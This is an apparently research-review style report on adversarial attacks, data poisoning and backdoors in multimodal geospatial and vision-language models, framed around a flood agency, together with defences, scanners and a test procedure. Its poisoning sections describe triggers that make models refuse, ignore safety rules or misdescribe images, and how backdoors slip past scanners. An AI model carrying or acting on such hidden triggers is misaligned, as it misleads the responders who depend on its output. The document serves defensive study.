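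A warning that the user might be wrong raised the share of answers within 1 km from 55% to 59% at the recognisable streets and made no measurable difference at the others. Floodwater covers many of the details that make a street recognisable, so photographs of a flooded district may well be among the harder ones to locate. If a model relies on a false location as heavily as it did on these true ones, a false geotag would have the most influence on photographs that contain the least evidence against it.

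Other checks don't depend on recognising the scene. Zhang and Wang cite a 2018 method that works out the sun's position from a shadow and compares it with the position expected at the claimed time and place. It caught 91.5% of falsified photographs, but it needs a visible shadow, and the sun's position is almost the same in neighbouring villages.

### Models that take coordinates as input

The models in these tests received place names rather than coordinates. No published study appears to have tested an attack that falsifies the coordinates given to a model combining imagery, text and location. The closest experiments show only how much such models depend on location.

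Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues used GeoCLIP's coordinate encoder to help label photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, image features alone scored 0.234, coordinates alone scored 0.249, and the two together scored 0.362. Because the results depended this much on location, false coordinates could probably change many labels. But the image features came from an older technique, and coordinates would add less to a modern image encoder.

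*GeoCore-9B* (2026) comes closer to an attack. It describes a model that generates satellite images from a caption and metadata, including coordinates. One experiment removed the coordinates, kept the caption and random starting noise fixed, and used a separate classifier to predict the region from each generated image. The classifier was right 48.5% of the time with the coordinates and 17.5% without them. The coordinates clearly shaped the images, but the experiment only removed them and did not replace them with false ones.

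*GAIR* (2025) tested the effect of wrong coordinates during training. The model uses location to align street-level pictures with satellite images. A short period of further training with random errors in the coordinates lowered its later performance, and larger errors lowered it more. An attacker would choose the errors rather than add them at random.

Language models that receive coordinates as digits might detect a false location in the wrong country, but probably not one close to the true location. In *GPSBench* (2026), models named the right country for 59% to 97% of coordinates, but the right city for only 1% to 23%.

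An attacker has much less freedom with coordinates than with pixels, because a location has only two values to adjust and so the attacker can reach only the embeddings of actual places. GeoCLIP's developers also shifted the coordinates at random during training, typically by about 150 m, which should keep tiny changes from having large effects. This limits attacks that depend on subtle changes, but an attacker can still enter the coordinates of the wrong village.

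False coordinates can also do harm without entering a model. When the agency looks up a district's ready-made embedding from an ordinary year, it uses the coordinates only to select which embedding to retrieve. If the coordinates are false, the agency gets a genuine embedding of the wrong place, and a check of the embedding itself would find nothing unusual.

The same can happen when a system uses a claimed location to narrow its search. Vivanco Cepeda and colleagues found that restricting GeoCLIP to coordinates within 25 km of the known city raised the share of images it placed within 1 km of their true location from 14% to 26%. If the claimed city were false and far from the true location, every answer would be wrong but still agree with the claim.

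## Whether the other sensors correct a false one

A false position can go unchallenged because the agency may have nothing else that shows where a report came from. Its flood map is better protected, in theory, because the optical and radar images cover the same ground. Suppose the agency has also added an elevation map, which shows where water could collect. If someone falsifies the optical image, the other two inputs still contain true information about the flood, but the fused result may not reflect it.

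### The case for redundancy

Suppose three sensors each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote fails only when at least two err at once, which happens 2.8% of the time. To beat the vote, an attacker has to falsify two sensors, which may mean breaking into two archives. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, describe the expectation that a model with redundant inputs should be able to answer from the ones that still work, because physically separate sensors seldom fail together.

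In satellite mapping, a second sensor can correct many of the errors caused by cloud. Chen and Bruzzone (2021), in *Self-supervised SAR-optical Data Fusion*, made land-cover maps from optical images, from radar images and from both. Cloud caused errors in the optical map, and adding radar greatly reduced them, though some remained. The radar map showed an airport as water, presumably because smooth runways reflect radar much as calm water does. Adding optical images clearly reduced that error too.

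*Multi-Modal Temporal Attention Models for Crop Mapping from Satellite Time Series* (2021) tested models that combine optical and radar data by removing optical images from the input. The models' performance barely changed until half of those images were missing. The design that ran a separate classifier on each sensor's data and combined the results at the end coped best, and it still beat radar alone with 90% of the optical images gone. The design that joined the data at the start coped worst.

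Research on deliberate attacks also offers some support. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI*, found that medical models combining images and text resisted attacks better than models using only one of the two.

However, a missing image is much easier to handle than a false one, because a model can learn to discount a gap or a white patch of cloud, but a subtly altered image looks like an ordinary clear one. Many models may not even discount cloud. According to *Heterogeneous SAR-optical fusion for near-real-time land use and land cover mapping* (2026), researchers develop most optical-radar models on clear or high-quality optical images, effectively assuming that the optical features are reliable throughout the image.

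### How one score outweighs two

Suppose the agency's system gives each input a score for "flooded", adds the scores, and marks a place as flooded if the sum is above zero. For one village, the optical score is +1.0, the radar score +0.8 and the elevation score +0.4, so the sum is +2.2. An attack on the optical image lowers the optical score to −3.0. Radar and elevation still point to a flood, but the sum falls to −1.8 and the village disappears from the flood map.

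A majority vote would have given "flooded", two to one. Adding the scores gives the wrong answer because nothing limits how much one score can count, and an attacker searches for an extreme score.

The agency could cap each score at plus or minus 1. The attacked optical score then counts as −1.0, the sum is +0.2, and the village stays on the map.

The cap does harm when one sensor gives a very high score that is correct. Suppose a levee breaks on a windy day. A clear optical image shows brown water across the whole village and scores +3.0. Waves have roughened the water, so it no longer looks dark in the radar image, which scores −0.8. The village stands on ground that rarely floods, so elevation scores −0.4. Without the cap, the scores add up to +1.8 and the system correctly detects the flood. With the cap, the total is −0.2 and the system misses it.

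The scores in the levee case are the attacked scores with every sign reversed. Any rule that treats evidence for and against a flood alike must therefore get one case right and the other wrong. An agency that considers missing a flooded village worse than making an unnecessary trip could cap only the negative scores. This would get both cases right, but an attacker could still fake floods and cause boats to be sent where they aren't needed.

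### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The first tests of attacks on a single sensor used street scenes and videos rather than satellite images, and their networks are now old. In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked MFNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene using a colour image and a thermal image. They scored the network by the overlap between predicted and true areas, and measured how much of its normal score it kept under attack.

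With a perturbation budget of 20/255, projected gradient descent left 37% of the score when it attacked only the colour image, 41% when it attacked only the thermal image, and 28% when it attacked both. At 40/255, attacking the colour image alone brought the score down to 29%, and attacking the thermal image as well lowered it by only about one more point.

These figures may overstate the network's robustness. At the smallest budget, a single-step attack did more damage than the iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack had not found the worst case.

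Yang and colleagues, in work first presented in 2021, tested models with three inputs and attacked one input at a time, so most of the inputs were always clean. One model, which recognises actions in kitchen videos from pictures, motion and sound, named the right verb 59% of the time when nothing was attacked. With any one input attacked, that fell to 0.2% or less. Models trained on only the two untouched inputs got 50% to 56%, so those inputs still contained enough information for a better answer.

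A second version averaged the scores of three separate classifiers, like the sum in the flood example, and also fell below 1%. Combining separate classifiers at the end had worked best when satellite images were missing, so a design that handles missing data well may still fail against false data.

Results on the other tasks varied more. For detecting cars in road scenes, average precision, which reflects both missed cars and false alarms, fell from 93.5 to 14.3 when the researchers attacked the camera image and to below 4 when they attacked either of the two depth maps. When they replaced one word per sentence in film reviews, a model that judged whether the reviews were positive or negative fell from 80% accuracy to 39.5%, which is worse than guessing. Attacks the researchers built on a single-input model also worked, so the attacker did not need to know how the model combined its inputs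 or what the other sensors recorded.

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tests patch attacks on six models that detect objects from cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The researchers attacked only the camera, which is harder for an attacker because lidar matters more for this task. A patch on an object cut that object's average detection score from 0.73 to 0.16 across the six models, while detection of other objects hardly changed.

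When the researchers put the patch on the road instead, the effect depended heavily on the model's design. Four models were practically unaffected, but the other two lost 38% and 57% of their average precision for pedestrians and vehicles that had no patch on them. Those two models merge the sensors' features across a map of the whole scene, which may explain how a patch in one spot could affect objects elsewhere. Flood maps also cover whole scenes, so an agency should probably check for errors well beyond the altered part of an image.

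Fusion helped a little in these tests. A camera-only model lost 90% of its detection score for an object with a patch, compared with 79% on average for the fused models. Cheng and colleagues also tried a physical patch on a closed road, and it lowered the average detection score for three pedestrians from 0.67 to 0.22. For that test, they paired their photographs with existing lidar scans of a similar scene instead of recording new ones.

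### Optical and radar images

The best evidence on optical-radar fusion comes from Cui, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CAGMC-Defence*. They trained networks to sort land in the Chinese province of Hubei into seven classes, such as water, cropland and road, using optical images, radar images or both. They attacked the networks with full access to the weights, changing each pixel value by at most 0.01. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is less than three brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

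The table shows the percentage of the land each network classified correctly under the strongest of three attacks, a variant of projected gradient descent.

| Network | No attack | Optical attacked | Radar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical only | 82.4 | 39.9 | Not affected | Not applicable |
| Radar only | 84.6 | Not affected | 55.6 | Not applicable |
| Optical and radar fused | 87.8 | 66.4 | 76.6 | 61.3 |

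Whether fusion helped depends on the comparison. When the optical image was attacked, the fused network was right 66.4% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the optical-only network, which agrees with the medical result. But a network that had never received the optical image would have been right 84.6% of the time, so the agency would have done better to discard the optical image if it had known the image was false.

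Attacking the radar instead had the same effect. The fused network scored 76.6%, while an untouched optical image alone would have given 82.4%. In both cases, the second sensor reduced the damage but did not correct it.

Attacking radar as well as optical imagery lowered accuracy by only another five points, to 61.3%. A better coordinated attack might gain much more from a second sensor. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Example Generation With Pseudo-Siamese Adversarial Generative Networks*, argue that separately computed changes to two modalities can work against each other. They trained a generator for each modality and rewarded the generators for pushing the result in a consistent direction. Accuracy fell from about 82% to 0.2% on one network and 4% on another. The attack budgets may have differed, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but the result gives some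 support to the idea that an attacker benefits from attacking both modalities together. Li, Cao and colleagues also found fusion models vulnerable even when they attacked only one modality.

These figures are for land cover in general, and Cui and colleagues used a single dataset. A network could keep most of its overall accuracy while becoming much worse at identifying a rarer class, and the flood agency needs it to identify water.

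### Why training makes a network lean on one input

A network can have two good sensors and still rely mainly on one, because of how the training error reaches them. In the flood example, let *p* be the probability of "flooded" that the system computes from the sum of the three scores. If the place really is flooded and the loss is −log *p*, training pushes every score upwards with the same force:

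$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i}=1-p,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1+s_2+s_3)}}$$

At the start, the scores are near zero, *p* is 0.5, and each score gets a push of 0.5. Suppose flooded fields are easy to recognise in optical images, so the optical score soon reaches +3. Then *p* is 0.95, and the push on the radar score is only 0.05, a tenth of what it was. The radar encoder almost stops learning from that example, although it could have learned to recognise the flood from radar alone. Researchers call the resulting imbalance *modality preference*.

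Preference matters for security because it lowers the amount of tampering needed. Let *S* be the sum of the scores and *L<sub>i</sub>* the most that score *i* can change for each unit of change in its input. An attack on input *i* alone cannot reverse the answer unless the change is at least

$$r_i=\frac{S}{L_i}$$

In the village example, the sensor scores sum to 2.2. If the optical score can move by 0.5 for each brightness level, an attacker needs to change the optical image by at least 4.4 levels. If the radar score can move by only 0.1 per level, an attack on radar needs at least 22. The smaller number limits the safety of the whole system. Adding a fourth sensor with a score of +0.3 would raise the optical figure only from 4.4 to 5, while halving the optical score's sensitivity would raise it to 8.8. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (2024) examines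 how a model's preference for certain modalities limits its robustness and why attacks on particular modalities succeed. It also introduces a training procedure designed to increase the robustness that can be guaranteed.

Recent measurements on cars fit this account. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar. In one of them, CRN, heavy motion blur in the camera image lowered average precision for object detection by 25%, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by 3%. In a model that estimates distances, the same blur made the average error five times as large, while radar depth errors of 200% raised it by 13%.

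The disturbances were ordinary blur, lens distortion and false radar points, and the researchers did not optimise them against the models. An optimised attack on the radar could well do more harm.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' dependence on dense camera features and to the way they filter radar. The object detectors usually look for objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. This removes many false radar points, but it must also remove true ones when an attack has hidden the object from the camera, which is when the radar would be useful. Good resistance to false radar is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a model that did not use radar would resist it perfectly.

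The fused optical-radar network may rely more on one sensor too, in this case the optical one. It lost 21 points when Cui and colleagues attacked the optical image and only 11 when they attacked the radar, even though radar alone was more accurate. Some of that difference must come from optical images being easier to attack, because the optical-only network also lost more than the radar-only one. The published figures don't show how much.

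### Fusion trained to leave an input out

Yang and colleagues also built a defence. They added a small network that compares the features from all the inputs and estimates which one, if any, is the odd one out. The model then mixes several versions of the fused result:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\,e_i$$

Here *k* is the number of inputs. Each of the first *k* versions, *e<sub>i</sub>*, leaves out input *i*, and the last version uses all of them. The weight *o<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated probability that input *i* is false, and the last weight is the estimated probability that all inputs are genuine. With optical, radar and elevation inputs, there would be four versions. If the small network estimated a 90% probability that the optical image was false, nine tenths of the result would come from the version that uses only radar and elevation.

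The researchers trained the new parts on examples with one input attacked and left the encoders unchanged. They then attacked the finished model with full knowledge of the defence. Average precision for cars stayed between 85 and 90, compared with between 2 and 14 for the undefended model. On clean data, the defence lowered precision by about three points. In the kitchen videos, the model predicted the right verb 47% to 49% of the time under attack, close to the 50% to 56% achievable with only the two clean inputs.

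The defence depends on the inputs overlapping. In road scenes, where all three inputs show the same objects, the small network identified the attacked input at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos, where a sound may have little to do with a movement, it did so 73% to 89% of the time, and it correctly recognised untouched inputs only 67% of the time. The flood system's inputs may also overlap less, as in the videos, because an elevation map is the same before and during a flood.

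It also needs at least three inputs, and only one of them can be false. If the agency fuses only optical and radar images, it can tell from a disagreement that something is wrong but not which image to drop. The tests covered only digital attacks, computed in ten steps, and did not include generated images or physical patches.

Cui and colleagues built a network that keeps optical and radar data separate in its early layers and works out which parts of the scene are related in each. It multiplies the two sets of relations together, so a relation counts strongly only if it is strong in both. They also trained the network on attacked examples as well as clean ones, a method called *adversarial training*.

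Under attacks with the same budget as before, the defended network was right at least 87.4% of the time when the optical image was the target and at least 86.5% of the time when radar was. This time, fusion did better than the untouched sensor would have done alone.

Nearly all the protection came from the training. When the researchers attacked both sensors with projected gradient descent at five times the earlier budget, the undefended network scored 28%. The new fusion design alone raised that to 33%, the training alone to 82%, and the two together to 87%. An agency that is offered a product with "robust fusion" should ask what attacks the maker used in training.

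The kind of attack also matters. A version trained only on the strongest attack scored 85.7% against that attack but 74.7% against ordinary projected gradient descent. Even 74.7% is misleadingly high, because the kappa for that test was only 0.15. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for a perfect map. The network probably got much of its score from the most common kinds of land.

### Certified defences

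All these results come from particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. A *certified* defence has a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe *MMCert* as the first such defence for multimodal models.

MMCert shows the model a small random sample of each input, such as a few frames of a video and a few moments of its sound. It repeats this 100 times and takes the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few frames, most samples will contain none of them, so the attacker cannot influence those answers.

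Let *q* be the share of possible samples that contain nothing altered. At worst, the attacker turns every other sample from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner then loses at most 1 − *q* of the vote and the runner-up gains at most 1 − *q*, so the answer is safe if the winner's original lead is large enough:

$$p_A-p_B\ \ge\ 2(1-q)$$

One test involved recognising emotions in video clips, each with 108 picture frames and 79,380 audio frames. Each sample kept 5 picture frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight frames of each kind, about 61% of samples contain no changed frames, so the winning answer needs a lead of at least 78 percentage points to be guaranteed. MMCert could guarantee a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips under this attack, while an earlier method that pooled both inputs into one could guarantee none. With ten changed frames of each kind,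 MMCert's figure also fell to zero.

The guarantee covers only attacks that change a limited number of elements. In a test on road images, each sample kept 9,000 of about 466,000 pixels from the colour image and 1,000 pixels from the depth image. Under the formula, the guarantee cannot hold once more than half the samples contain an altered pixel. That happens at about 35 changed pixels in the colour image, enough to fill a square roughly six pixels wide, and at about 320 in the depth image. Wang and colleagues therefore advise taking fewer elements from whichever input an attacker can alter most, as long as accuracy on clean data does not suffer.

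A small patch might fall within these limits, but a generated image or a perturbation that slightly changes every pixel does not. The guarantee would therefore not cover most of the attacks on satellite images described so far. It also has a very small chance of being wrong because it rests on random samples.

The cap in the flood example gives a cruder guarantee that covers any change to one input, even a complete forgery. A capped score can fall by at most 2, from +1 to −1, so an attacker with access to one input cannot reverse a "flooded" result whose capped total is above 2. The village's total of 2.2 meets this condition. But with three sensors, a total above 2 requires high scores from nearly all of them, which is least likely at the edge of the water, where the agency may be most unsure whether to send a boat.

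## Poisoned training data and compromised encoders

Capping a score limits the harm from one false image, but an attacker who tampers with an encoder before the agency installs it can choose in advance which images it will misread. *Data poisoning* means adding false examples to a model's training data. It can make the model misjudge one particular image, or it can plant a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern called the *trigger*. Someone who controls the model's weights can also plant a backdoor without changing the training data.

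### How a false caption changes an image encoder

Contrastive training treats every pair in the data as a true match. If the data include a photograph of a flooded street captioned "a dry road in summer", training makes the embeddings of the photograph and the caption more similar by moving one or both of them.

To corrupt the image encoder, an attacker needs training to move the photograph's embedding toward the embeddings of its false captions. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, encouraged this by pairing one image with many different captions that all mentioned the false label. Many genuine images have similar captions, so moving all the caption embeddings would raise the loss on those images, and moving the one image's embedding is simpler.

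Researchers trained CLIP-type models on captioned images from the web. With three false pairs among three million, the models gave the attacker's chosen image the attacker's label 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible labels. To plant a backdoor, they put a small checkerboard patch on many different images and gave them captions with the false label. With about 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the patch triggered the false label about half the time. The similarity between two unrelated images rose from about 0.1 to 0.78 when both had the patch.

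In a separate test, 300 poisoned pairs had about the same effect in a dataset of 50,000 as in one of three million, so the number of poisoned pairs may matter more than their share of the data.

An error in an embedding can spread to every later task that starts from it, but the results show that some tasks can escape it. When Carlini and Terzis poisoned a single image, the error affected both classification by comparison with label texts and a small classifier trained on the embeddings. With a backdoor, comparison with label texts could fail while the trained classifier still worked. Users of published embeddings often train small classifiers, so this kind of backdoor may harm them less than it harms people who search images by text.

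### A backdoored encoder inside a vision-language model

Many vision-language models use a public image encoder without changing its weights. Liu and Zhang (2025) exploited this with an attack called BadVision, described in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. They chose a target image and computed a single faint pattern that, when added to any image, moved its embedding towards the target's. The pattern changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the full range. They then fine-tuned the encoder on 5,000 ordinary images until adding the pattern reliably produced an embedding close to the target's, while keeping the embeddings of clean images nearly unchanged.

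The researchers put the altered encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. The models' captions for images with the trigger described the main subject of the target picture 98% to 100% of the time. Without a backdoor, a similar pattern succeeded 10% to 53% of the time on LLaVA, depending on the image collection, and at most 3% of the time on MiniGPT-4. The backdoor also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training.

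LLaVA's scores on clean images fell by only 1.4 points on average across eight benchmarks, so the attack was hard to detect from those scores. When the trigger was present, LLaVA correctly answered about 15% of open-ended questions and 54% of yes-or-no questions, the latter being close to the rate expected from guessing.

A duty officer might catch an ordinary altered image by noticing that a tile is labeled "flooded" but its caption describes a dry field. A backdoor that replaces the whole scene with another could defeat this check, because the label and caption would probably both match the false scene.

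### Text triggers and image triggers

A trigger can also be a word or phrase. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares 12 attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, mostly with about 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. The attacks have five aims: to make the model refuse to answer, add the attacker's text to an answer, ignore safety rules, swap one concept for another, or describe a different picture.

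Text triggers worked at least 97% of the time for four of the five aims. When the training examples contained both a text trigger and an image trigger, the text trigger alone later activated the backdoor almost as often as the two together. The image trigger alone succeeded at most 9% of the time for the same four aims.

Image triggers varied more in how well they worked. A small patch never made LLaVA refuse to answer when 1% of the data was poisoned, but it did so 99% of the time at 5%. A pattern blended across the whole image worked well on LLaVA even at 1%, but less well on Qwen. Text triggers therefore need less poisoned data, but builders can't safely ignore image triggers.

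Swapping concepts was the hardest aim to achieve, and it is the closest to turning "flooded" into "dry". Text triggers succeeded at it 18% to 78% of the time. But if such a trigger worked in the agency's model, the attacker could make the model misdescribe a satellite image by putting the chosen phrase in a field report, without access to the image itself.

### Demonstrated and inferred risks for geospatial models

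Researchers have demonstrated backdoors in models that take only overhead images. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes an early study on land-use and road-quality images, and *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) extends backdoor attacks to invisible triggers and to networks that label every pixel.

More recent work makes public encoders look riskier. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that fine-tuning on trusted, clean data greatly weakened backdoors. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. They prepared it with one collection of overhead images, then fine-tuned the encoders on clean images from another. The trigger then changed the answer to "parking lot"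 for 87% of images of other scenes with a ResNet-50 encoder, 49% with CLIP's image encoder and 40% with DINOv2. The attacker has to anticipate the later task fairly well. In a test with images of digits, the success rate fell from 45% to almost nothing when the victim fine-tuned on a different digit collection.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence from a model that combines images and text. It tested versions of CLIP in which a small added network uses each image to adjust the text prompts for the labels. The backdoor is in that network, and CLIP's own encoders are unchanged. A trigger in the image barely moves the image's embedding, but it changes the prompts and so shifts the text embedding of the attacker's label. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, the triggers worked about 95% of the time for classes used in training, averaged over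 four kinds of backdoor. The outputs were labels, so the result does not cover maps or written reports.

| Source | What an attacker could change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | How the encoder responds to a trigger | Demonstrated on overhead images by Jin and colleagues |
| Small network added to CLIP | How an image adjusts the text prompts | Demonstrated on satellite images by Jindal and colleagues |
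| Scraped captions | Images and their captions | Demonstrated on general images by Carlini and Terzis; inferred for geospatial models |
| Open map data | Labels or captions for satellite tiles | Inferred |
| Geotagged posts | Photographs and their coordinates | Inferred |
| Published embeddings | The encoder, its source images or the finished files | Inferred |

Anyone can edit open map data such as OpenStreetMap, which can supply captions for satellite tiles. An editor controls the caption but not the tile, so they can't add a patch to the image. They could still mislabel tiles that share a real feature, such as blue tarpaulins on roofs, and that feature might become the trigger. Poisoning 0.01% of a million tiles would require false captions on only 100, although other volunteers might correct the edits before a model builder downloads the map.

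Repeated training data may create a backdoor without an attacker. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found 798 similar birthday-cake images with an identical caption in a public collection. They also recovered a pattern from a released OpenCLIP model that made the model label 99% of test images as the cake. This suggests an accidental backdoor but doesn't prove one, because such searches can also find patterns that fool a clean model.

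An attacker who posts geotagged photographs controls both the image and the coordinates in each training pair. Several photographs with the same false coordinates could teach a model like GeoCLIP to place a certain kind of street in the wrong village. Text used in training can also affect a model that doesn't accept text as input once it is finished. An edit to a Wikipedia article before AlphaEarth's training might have influenced its embeddings, though probably only slightly, because the model also learned from many other kinds of data.

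Published embeddings could be wrong because the producer used a compromised encoder or because someone altered the files afterwards. A backdoor in the encoder would affect the embeddings only if its trigger was in the imagery when the producer computed them, and a trigger in one image might have little effect on an embedding that condenses a whole year of imagery.

### Records, hashes and scans of training data

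A builder can start by recording where each image, caption and coordinate came from, when they downloaded it, and who could have edited it. With a dated copy of the map data, an investigator can look for sudden changes shortly before the download.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file gives a different hash. Huang and colleagues point out that curators of large web collections often keep only a list of links, so someone who buys an expired web domain can put a new picture behind an old link. If the curator recorded the original file's hash, a model builder can detect the swap. The same check works for weights and published embeddings, provided the hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't edit. But a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, so a backdoor planted earlier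 will pass.

Builders can also scan the training data. Some older methods look for examples with an unusually low training loss. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that this works poorly with contrastive training because the loss on poisoned examples tends to fall about as fast as the loss on clean ones.

Huang and colleagues instead looked for images in sparse parts of the embedding space. They trained a model on the suspect data and compared images in random batches of about a thousand. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch rarely contains two poisoned images, so a poisoned one usually has no close neighbours. One of their scores is

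$$\text{score}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance from an image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, and *N<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) is the set of *k* images nearest to *q*. If *d<sub>k</sub>* is 0.6 for the image and 0.3 for each of its neighbours, the score is 2, which makes the image suspicious.

With a ResNet-50 encoder, this score ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack tested. With a vision transformer, it did so 71% to 99% of the time, depending on the attack. The 71% was for an attack that put the trigger only on images whose captions already fitted the false label. That attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

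Removing the most suspicious 10% of the data and retraining cut most attacks' success rates to below 1%, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. But in a collection of three million, this discards 300,000 images to remove perhaps 300 poisoned ones. Anyone building a flood model should check what the filter removes, because genuine floods are rare and might look like outliers too.

### Scans of the finished model

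A buyer who has only the model's weights can search for a backdoor's trigger. CLIP-Inspector takes 1,000 unrelated images and, for each possible label, looks for one faint pattern that makes the model assign that label to every image it is added to. If such a pattern is far easier to find for one label than for the rest, the model probably has a backdoor.

Jindal and colleagues report that CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Their design implies that 40 of the 50 had backdoors, so a scanner that flagged every model would have scored 80%. About ten clean models are also too few to establish the false-alarm rate. A better measure is how well the scores separate backdoored models from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. CLIP-Inspector scored 0.973 on this measure, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods.

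Other scanners have missed well-hidden backdoors. DECREE, which needs no list of labels, missed both BadVision encoders. Liu and Zhang had trained the encoders to ignore patterns other than the real trigger, including the kind that DECREE searches for. In tests by Jin and colleagues on ResNet-50, DECREE flagged none of ten backdoored models, five of which had been fine-tuned. Neural Cleanse flagged one but did not rank the true target among its five most suspicious labels. CLIP-Inspector caught all five of their CLIP models.

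A clean scan therefore means little unless the scanner suits the model. CLIP-Inspector also needs a list of labels, which a model that writes free text doesn't have. Outsiders can't use any of these scanners on AlphaEarth, because the scanners need the model's weights.

### Comparison with a second encoder

The agency could run a second encoder from a different developer, trained on different data. The two sets of embeddings aren't directly comparable, but the agency can compare the labels they lead to, or which stored images each encoder places nearest to a new tile. If the agency uses published embeddings, it can compare them with another producer's in the same way. If the encoder is public, as Tessera's is, the agency can also recompute a sample of the embeddings from independently obtained imagery.

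Testing an encoder only on clean images is a weak check for backdoors. In BadVision, the backdoored CLIP encoder's embeddings of clean images had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original encoder's. The two encoders' embeddings would differ sharply only on images with the trigger, so the agency would also need to compare them on live images. Two encoders built from the same public weights could share a backdoor and produce the same wrong output, which this comparison would miss.

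### Repair after discovery

The safest repair is to remove the bad data and retrain from weights that predate the tampering, which is possible only if the builder kept the training data and those earlier weights. Quicker repairs can appear to work and then fail. Jin and colleagues took a fine-tuned model and removed the neurons that clean images rarely activated. This cut the trigger's success rate from 87% to 20% but also reduced accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training on clean data restored the accuracy, but the trigger's success rate rose to 48%.

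Retraining with the help of a known clean encoder cut the attack's success rate to 0.3%, but fine-tuning then brought it back to 20%. CLIP-Inspector did better on CLIP by fine-tuning the model on images that contained the recovered trigger but had correct labels. This reduced the success rate to about 2%, with 95% accuracy on clean images. A buyer should repeat the tests after the last round of fine-tuning, since an encoder that passes on delivery can still have a dormant backdoor.

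Sometimes the first sign of a backdoor is a single misclassified image. *Mudjacking* (Liu, Reiter and Gong, 2024) compares that image with a correctly classified one of the same kind. It finds the pixels that best explain why the two embeddings differ, treats them as the trigger, and adjusts the encoder to ignore them. The method assumes the trigger is confined to one part of the image, so it may not suit a faint pattern spread over every pixel.

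They also found that repairing only the downstream classifier was not enough, because the embeddings it receives are already wrong. Repairing the encoder changes its embeddings, so users may have to retrain their classifiers. A producer of published embeddings would have to recompute its archive and tell every user which version to discard, which is hard without a record of who downloaded the embeddings.

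## Testing how far an attack spreads

To measure how often one false input would change where a flood agency sends its boats, testers have to run the whole system, from the altered input to the final ranking, because a scan of an encoder does not measure this.

### A test procedure

1. Map the points where modalities meet. Jain and colleagues treat the encoders, the fusion stage, the joint embedding space and the decoder that produces the output as separate places to attack. In the flood system, the map would include the matching of reports to tiles, the optical-radar network, the summary model's prompt, the lookup of ready-made embeddings by coordinates, and the ranking formula.
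2. Alter one input at a time and keep the others identical. Include plain falsifications, such as a false report or an edited geotag, as well as computed perturbations.
3. Record the effect at each stage, from the embedding through the retrieved texts, labels and flood map to the summary and ranking.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of equal size.
5. Repeat it with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the system's defences.
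6. Report success rates over all the inputs tested, including those where the attack failed early.

The tester should also run the unaltered scenes twice. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a summary may change without any attack.

An attack's measured success also depends on what testers count as an effect. When Han and colleagues counted any change in GeoRSCLIP's top five texts, CloudWeb beat random clouds by only six percentage points, 99.7% to 93.3%. When they counted weather texts, its lead was 38 points. A tester who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make the same attack look trivial or serious.

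Two changes with the same perturbation budget can still differ greatly in average size, so a fairer control takes the attack's own perturbation and randomly flips the signs of its values. Each value then changes by as much as before, but its direction is now random rather than chosen for the attack. Flipping the signs also breaks up smooth patterns, so it helps to add a second control that uses the perturbation computed for another scene. For a false position, the control could be a shift of the same distance in a random direction.

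The adaptive attack should target the final result. Let *R* measure how far a village falls in the ranking, and let *D* be the alarm score of whatever check the agency has installed. The tester looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;R(x+\delta)-\lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

where *λ* sets how much weight to give to avoiding the alarm. An attack that only moves the embedding may waste much of its budget on changes that the ranking ignores.

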